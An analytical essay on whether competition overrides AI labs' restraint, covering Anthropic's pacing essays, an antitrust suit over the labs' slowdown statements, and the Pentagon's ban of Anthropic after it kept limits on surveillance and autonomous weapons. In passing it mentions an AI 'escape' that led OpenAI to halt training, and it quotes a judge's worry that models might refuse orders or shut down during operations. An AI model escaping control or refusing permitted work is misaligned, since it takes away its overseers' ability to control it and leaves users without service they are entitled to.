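*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Anthropic gave a similar reason in February when it dropped its promise to pause. A lab that would pause if not for its rivals would say this, but so would a lab that was happy to race. If nine in ten labs of the first kind and eight in ten of the second would say it, hearing it would shift even odds that a lab is the first kind only to 9 to 8.

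Amodei's November essay contains better clues about his motives. He calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and only the infeasibility depends on what others do. He wants AI's medical and economic benefits, and would want them even if Anthropic had no competitors. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. By his account, then, Anthropic continues partly because it is confident that it can, not just because it has rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

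Statements against a speaker's own interest deserve more trust, but calling for a slowdown may not have been one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares at the time. A leading company might welcome a rule that slows everyone and keeps it ahead, and Amodei promised that coordinated pacing wouldn't sacrifice "commercial advantage". His admission in November that being ahead "accelerates the field" is more persuasive, because it counts against Anthropic's strategy.

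*Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes Amodei describing that strategy differently on a podcast recorded before Anthropic released Claude 3, when he said that "we shouldn't be racing ahead". By November 2026, he was arguing that Anthropic can pull other companies toward safety more strongly if it leads. He may have learned something in between, but the principle changed in the direction that suited a company moving to the front. It would be more convincing if it had ever changed in a direction that didn't suit the company.

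The message also varied with the audience. Karpf notes that while Amodei was warning the public about speed, his company was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. A technology can be both dangerous and lucrative, but investors and the public were hearing about different parts of the company's plans.

rahulxyz would ignore everything the labs say about risk, because OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models within about two weeks of agreeing to slow down. That seems too harsh. The models must have been nearly finished, and Amodei had warned that progress would still seem fast. OpenAI also stopped training its best models, alone, eight days after Altman's post, though an escape prompted that and not the agreement.

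Amodei also describes rivalry making labs more careful. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. This is an anecdote from someone with a strategy to defend, but it has the elements that evidence of competition should have, namely a rival, something the rival lost and the rival's response. Few of the complaints about a race to the bottom are as specific.

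Private documents are usually better evidence of motive than essays, and lawsuits between Musk and OpenAI have made some public. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." In December 2018, Musk told OpenAI's leaders that the organization needed "billions per year immediately or forget it" to matter next to Google. OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary three months later.

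These emails show that the founders had rivalry with Google in mind from the beginning, and that it probably helped to change OpenAI's legal form. They are weaker evidence of competitive override than they seem, because if beating Google was part of the original purpose, the nonprofit was never meant to keep OpenAI out of a race, and there was less restraint to override. The emails may also give a skewed picture, since Altman was courting a donor who already worried about Google, and the two sides in a lawsuit release the documents that help them.

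A lab could instead prove its willingness by signing a conditional agreement. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding stops on training and release should take effect only once a set number of labs have signed, as some treaties do. Signing would not restrict a lab until then, so a lab held back only by competition would have little reason to refuse. The proposal of November 30 moves toward such an agreement, but nobody can sign it until the labs agree on what to measure.

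### The antitrust suit

On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They allege that the company leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). If they are right, the labs made similar statements because they had explicitly agreed to, not because of rivalry or a common cause.

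Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it doesn't forbid companies from acting alike. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court explained how a court should tell the two apart at the start of a case. Customers had sued the big regional telephone companies, inferring a conspiracy because the companies had all obstructed new competitors and stayed out of each other's territory. The Court threw the case out because each company had its own reasons to do both. A complaint has to contain facts that suggest an agreement, and conduct that fits independent decisions just as well isn't enough.

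The customers had also quoted one company's chief executive, who said that competing in a neighbor's territory "might be a good way to turn a quick dollar" but that this didn't make it right. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought the remark suggested an agreement not to compete. The majority noted that the executive had also called that business unsustainable in the same interview, and saw an ordinary commercial reason for staying out.

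Judges therefore look for evidence beyond similarity, such as private contacts or conduct that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema manager sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked them to restrict cheaper cinemas. The distributors did so, and the Court inferred an agreement because each knew that the plan depended on the others.

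The subscribers can point to some of this. Amodei issued a public invitation, and Altman answered "we will do the same." The labs' main excuse also helps the subscribers' case, because a lab that says it can't slow down alone implies that slowing down makes sense only if the others do too. Executives who say so in public are taking a legal risk, which makes the claim a little more believable.

But Altman promised to admit evaluators, which doesn't reduce what OpenAI sells, and Musk promised nothing. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would need government support, which suggests he didn't think he had an agreement yet. The labs also kept releasing models, so the plaintiffs may struggle to show even parallel conduct, let alone a conspiracy. The break-in also gave every lab its own reason to speak up that month.

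Labs now cite antitrust law as one reason for not slowing down. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Amodei wants an American antitrust waiver so that labs can coordinate. He has reason to want one. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court refused to accept safety as an excuse for not competing. Courts could reject the same defense from labs that agreed to delay their products.

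Others think antitrust law is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Altman said safety work needn't wait for a waiver. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, argues that labs already have several lawful ways to work together on safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. If they are right, the law explains why labs haven't agreed to limit how fast they develop AI, but not why they haven't done more of the joint work that is already legal.

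If the suit survives a motion to dismiss, the subscribers can demand the labs' internal messages about slowing down. The messages could show what the executives told each other before September 12, and whether any of them had wanted to slow down earlier but decided against it because of a rival.

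## When the Pentagon put the same demand to every lab

In January 2026 the Pentagon decided to buy AI only from companies that would let it use their models for any lawful purpose. OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted those terms. Anthropic refused, and the government banned it. This is the closest the industry has come to a natural experiment, because one buyer made the same demand of labs with different legal forms. Anthropic's refusal counts against the idea that competition always overrides a lab's restraint. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of legal form, since Anthropic differed from the other labs in many ways besides its trust.

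### The demand and the two exceptions

The demand comes from an AI strategy memorandum issued on January 9 by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave an under secretary 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. With that language in a contract, a supplier can't forbid a military use that the law allows. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* warned contractors that their willingness to accept such a clause might affect who won contracts.

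According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had already told Anthropic in the fall of 2025 that it must drop all its restrictions before Claude could join GenAI.mil, a new military platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. By January, its terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations, along with the foreign intelligence work it had permitted since 2024. It kept two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

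In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was instead that current models aren't reliable enough. He thought such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defense, and he offered to help the Pentagon with the research.

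Both limits existed only on paper. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

### From the deadline to the ban

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. According to Heck, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said he had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses.

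Hegseth threatened Anthropic with two penalties. He could declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems, and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. He could also use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26, pointing out that the threats implied both that Anthropic was a danger and that Claude was essential. He also promised to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it wanted to.

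President Trump acted before the deadline, ordering every federal agency at 3:47 p.m. on February 27 to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour after the order, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, that would have covered Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power.

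The formal letter, which arrived on March 4, was much narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it affected only customers who used Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had written the memorandum in which he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

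### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, within hours of the ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": Anthropic's two and one against using AI for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. If the contract does protect all three, Anthropic could have kept its limits and still done business with the Pentagon.

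The published wording is weaker than that list suggests. The table compares it with what Anthropic wanted.

| Subject | Anthropic's condition | OpenAI's contract, February 27 | OpenAI's contract, from March 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even where it is legal | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, in line with existing law | No intentional surveillance, including with data bought from companies |
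| Autonomous weapons | None for now | AI may not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Unchanged |
| Enforcement | Contract terms only | OpenAI runs the model on cloud servers, with its own filters and security-cleared staff | Unchanged, but agencies such as the NSA need a separate agreement |

The March amendment deals with Amodei's example of purchased data. But it prohibits only deliberate surveillance, and Anthropic had also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The contract requires human control of weapons only where another rule already requires it.

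OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards. It argues that an autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device, which the contract doesn't allow. That restriction is an obstacle for a drone that might lose its connection, but less of one for a weapon with a reliable link to a data center.

OpenAI also says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so the government can't loosen the limits by changing the rules. This soon became important because in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its main directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The order also requires contract clauses ensuring that no company can disable or degrade an AI system used for national security. OpenAI's filters are hard to reconcile with that requirement, because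 a filter that blocks a forbidden request also stops the system from doing what a user wants.

OpenAI said it signed because it thought the military needed strong models and because it wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the labs. It asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and opposed Anthropic's designation. It also wrote that it had previously stayed out of classified work because its safeguards weren't ready. Mowshowitz, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, adds that OpenAI had been happy to let Anthropic carry that burden. By this account, OpenAI wasn't eager for the business, though a company that had just taken over a rival's role during a public fight would want to appear reluctant.

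Amodei was much less charitable at the time, calling OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff. He later apologized for the tone and said the message didn't reflect his considered views.

### xAI, Google and the agreements of May 1

Hegseth had announced in January that Grok would be available on Pentagon networks, including classified ones, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). xAI reportedly agreed to unrestricted classified use in the week of Anthropic's deadline, according to a February 25 update to Just Security's *Big Tech’s Moment of Truth on AI Safety*. Google signed in the last week of April. The accounts of xAI's and Google's terms come from officials and the press, so they are less certain than the wording OpenAI published.

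On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the morning's press release named Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection, and that the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later. Some reports, including The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon’s terms* (2026), count only seven. Some of the eight were still settling the details of their contracts.

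The press release described the purpose as "lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), and Oracle (2026) used the phrase "lawful use" in its announcement. Of the eight companies, only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, run one of the five labs. Meta wasn't among the eight, although it had opened its Llama models to American defense users in 2024.

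Google and Amazon, both major shareholders in Anthropic, accepted terms that Anthropic had refused, and Anthropic kept refusing them. Common investors may make labs more alike in other ways, but they didn't in this case.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so on March 9 the company sued in two courts.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on March 26 and again on August 27, after considering the full record. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing the government, and had denied the company a fair process. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Nobody disputed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model after delivering it. The Pentagon had also cleared Anthropic for top-secret work while both disputed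 limits were in force.

The appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On September 25 it upheld that designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas warned in the majority opinion of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

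Katsas's worry applies even if Anthropic has no remote switch, because a model could refuse an order as a result of its training. But that could happen with any lab's model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May arguments, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that unpredictable technology and a supplier the government didn't trust were together reason enough. The main question is therefore whether the government may treat a supplier's open disagreement as a reason to distrust its product. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

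Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Lin blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, while the appeals court left the Pentagon free to keep Claude out of its own supply chain.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026). CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, also criticized the ruling for making contractors' position more uncertain (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

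The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's remaining designation stands until the full court acts.

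### What the refusal cost

The contract was small, worth at most $100 million a year. By May, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $30 billion a year, according to The Next Web, so the contract was at most about a third of 1% of revenue.

The penalties could have cost Anthropic far more. It told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It had also told its customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected. Both statements could be true if customers were more worried than they needed to be, but Anthropic had an obvious reason to play up the damage in court and play it down with customers.

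The ban didn't ruin Anthropic, whose valuation rose from $380 billion in February to about $900 billion by May. But Amodei couldn't have known that when he refused. Hegseth had just threatened to cut the company off from every business that worked with the Pentagon, and at least one rival had reportedly already signed.

The Pentagon had given contracts to four labs in 2025, and three of them accepted the new terms. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to give up the last two. Its refusal contradicts the strong form of competitive override, in which competition always overrides a lab's restraint. The record better fits a weaker form, in which rivals make restraint less likely.

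The refusal may also have made commercial sense. In January Amodei had published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Backing down a few weeks later would have damaged Anthropic's reputation for caution, which some customers are presumably paying for. Competition can make companies behave less alike, as Beckert argued, so the refusal doesn't show that Anthropic was ignoring the market.

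### Whether company design explains the split

Anthropic and OpenAI were both public benefit corporations when they made opposite choices about the Pentagon's demand. Their directors had much the same kind of duty, so public benefit status alone doesn't predict what a lab will do.

In *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), business law scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg argue that the important difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is in the bodies above them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust takes no profits and exists to supervise Anthropic's mission. The OpenAI Foundation owns shares in OpenAI and spends the proceeds on charity, starting with a $25 billion commitment to areas such as health and disease research.

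Suppose each company could earn $100 million a year from a military contract that makes some directors uneasy. OpenAI's directors can tell themselves that part of the money will eventually pay for medical research. Anthropic's directors don't have that excuse, so they must defend the contract as good for the safe development of AI. Eldar and Ørberg think this gives Anthropic less flexibility.

The mechanism is plausible, and Anthropic described its decision in similar terms when it told the California court that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". But other facts fit the theory badly.

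Amodei refused almost seven weeks before the Trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board, and the company held the same position afterward. OpenAI had moved into military work in 2024, well before its restructuring gave it the design that Eldar and Ørberg describe. Google and xAI, which had no charitable parent to fund, also signed.

Anthropic's legal structure also left it freer to accept the demand than the theory implies. Amodei opened his February statement by stressing the importance of using AI to defend democracies. A company that can present intelligence analysis and cyber operations as part of its mission could probably have presented "any lawful use" as part of it too. Eldar and Ørberg also mention the pressure on OpenAI to prepare for a share sale, but Anthropic filed for its own only three months after refusing the demand.

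No public record shows the Trust or the Foundation taking part in either decision. In the district court's account of the negotiations, Amodei and Heck act for Anthropic, and neither of Amodei's statements mentions the trustees. OpenAI describes its agreement without mentioning the Foundation or its safety committee. Either body may have discussed the matter privately. The trustees may also have influenced Anthropic without intervening, if its managers knew what the trustees would think of accepting the Pentagon's demand.

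Even without these problems, one refusal is weak evidence. If exactly one of the four labs was going to refuse and legal form made no difference, the lab with a trust would still have a one-in-four chance of being the one. So the refusal can multiply the odds that the Trust explains it by four at most. It is equally strong evidence for any other explanation that applies only to Anthropic.

### Leaders, staff and customers

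Leadership is probably the strongest of those other explanations. Amodei argued the case himself in three months of emails with Michael, and his January essay had made his views public. But the people who run Anthropic also helped create the Trust. If the same beliefs led them to set up a protective structure and to refuse the Pentagon, the two would go together even if the structure had no effect.

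Personal and political hostility may also have mattered. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left" company, and Amodei told his staff that the Pentagon disliked the company partly because it had not supported Trump. Michael's email of March 4 suggests that the two sides were close to agreeing on wording even after the ban. If so, different people might have reached a deal despite Anthropic's legal structure.

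Employee pressure doesn't distinguish the labs well. Staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March and again on April 22, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Google signed its classified deal about a week later. In 2018, a staff revolt led Google to give up a Pentagon contract. Employees there seem to have lost influence since then, although the brief doesn't show how many of them objected.

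The companies' other government business may explain more. SpaceX launches satellites for the military, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell it cloud computing. If they anger the Pentagon, they risk losing that business as well as their AI revenue. Anthropic had little to lose besides its sales of Claude. But OpenAI was in broadly the same position and signed, so other government business can't explain the difference between those two.

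### How the other sellers made the threat work

A lab may accept terms it dislikes because it fears a customer's threat, which is coercion, or because it fears losing business to a rival, which is competition. The Pentagon's demand was coercion, but it worked because labs feared losing business to rivals.

On February 24, the Pentagon threatened to ban Anthropic, which makes sense if the Pentagon can replace Claude, and also to force the company to supply Claude, which makes sense if it has no replacement. Each rival that signed made the ban easier for the Pentagon to carry out and therefore more credible.

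A simple formula captures this. Let *q* be the chance that the Pentagon can do without a particular lab. If it punishes only labs it can replace, then

expected cost of refusing = *q* × (value of the contract + size of the penalty).

Suppose the contract is worth $200 million and the penalty would cost $2 billion. If no other lab has signed and *q* is 10%, refusing costs $220 million on average. If several have signed and *q* is 90%, it costs $1.98 billion. The Pentagon's threat is the same in both cases, but the other labs' decisions make refusing nine times as costly. The effect of the shared demand therefore depends on what rivals do, so the two forces can't simply be added the way they are in the equation adapted from Manski.

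Just Security made a version of this argument before the deadline. Because there are only a few frontier models, the labs could have insisted on limits by all refusing together. xAI's agreement had already weakened that plan. An explicit pact to refuse might also have brought an antitrust suit like the one that followed the labs' statements about slowing down.

When the Pentagon announced the May agreements, Michael said it had wanted "diversity of supply" after learning that one partner didn't want to work on its terms. With eight suppliers, the Pentagon is less vulnerable to another refusal.

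Google's decision is harder to classify than xAI's. By late April, Google had seen the government ban Anthropic for refusing, and the district court later found that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company. Such an example puts pressure on every other supplier, including those that don't care what their rivals are doing. The timing also weakens the natural experiment, because xAI had to decide before anyone knew how far the government would go and Google decided afterward.

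OpenAI reached a deal on the day Anthropic lost its place, and that speed looks more like competition. But OpenAI and the Pentagon could hardly have negotiated the whole deal in a few hours, so OpenAI had probably been preparing to sign before it knew Anthropic was out. It may have wanted the business, been responding to the January memorandum, or, as it said, been trying to calm the dispute.

Anthropic was never completely replaceable. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, and the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's new Mythos model despite the ban, according to Breaking Defense. White House officials met Amodei in April to discuss working together on Mythos. A lab with the same principles but a weaker model would have found it much harder to refuse the Pentagon's demand.
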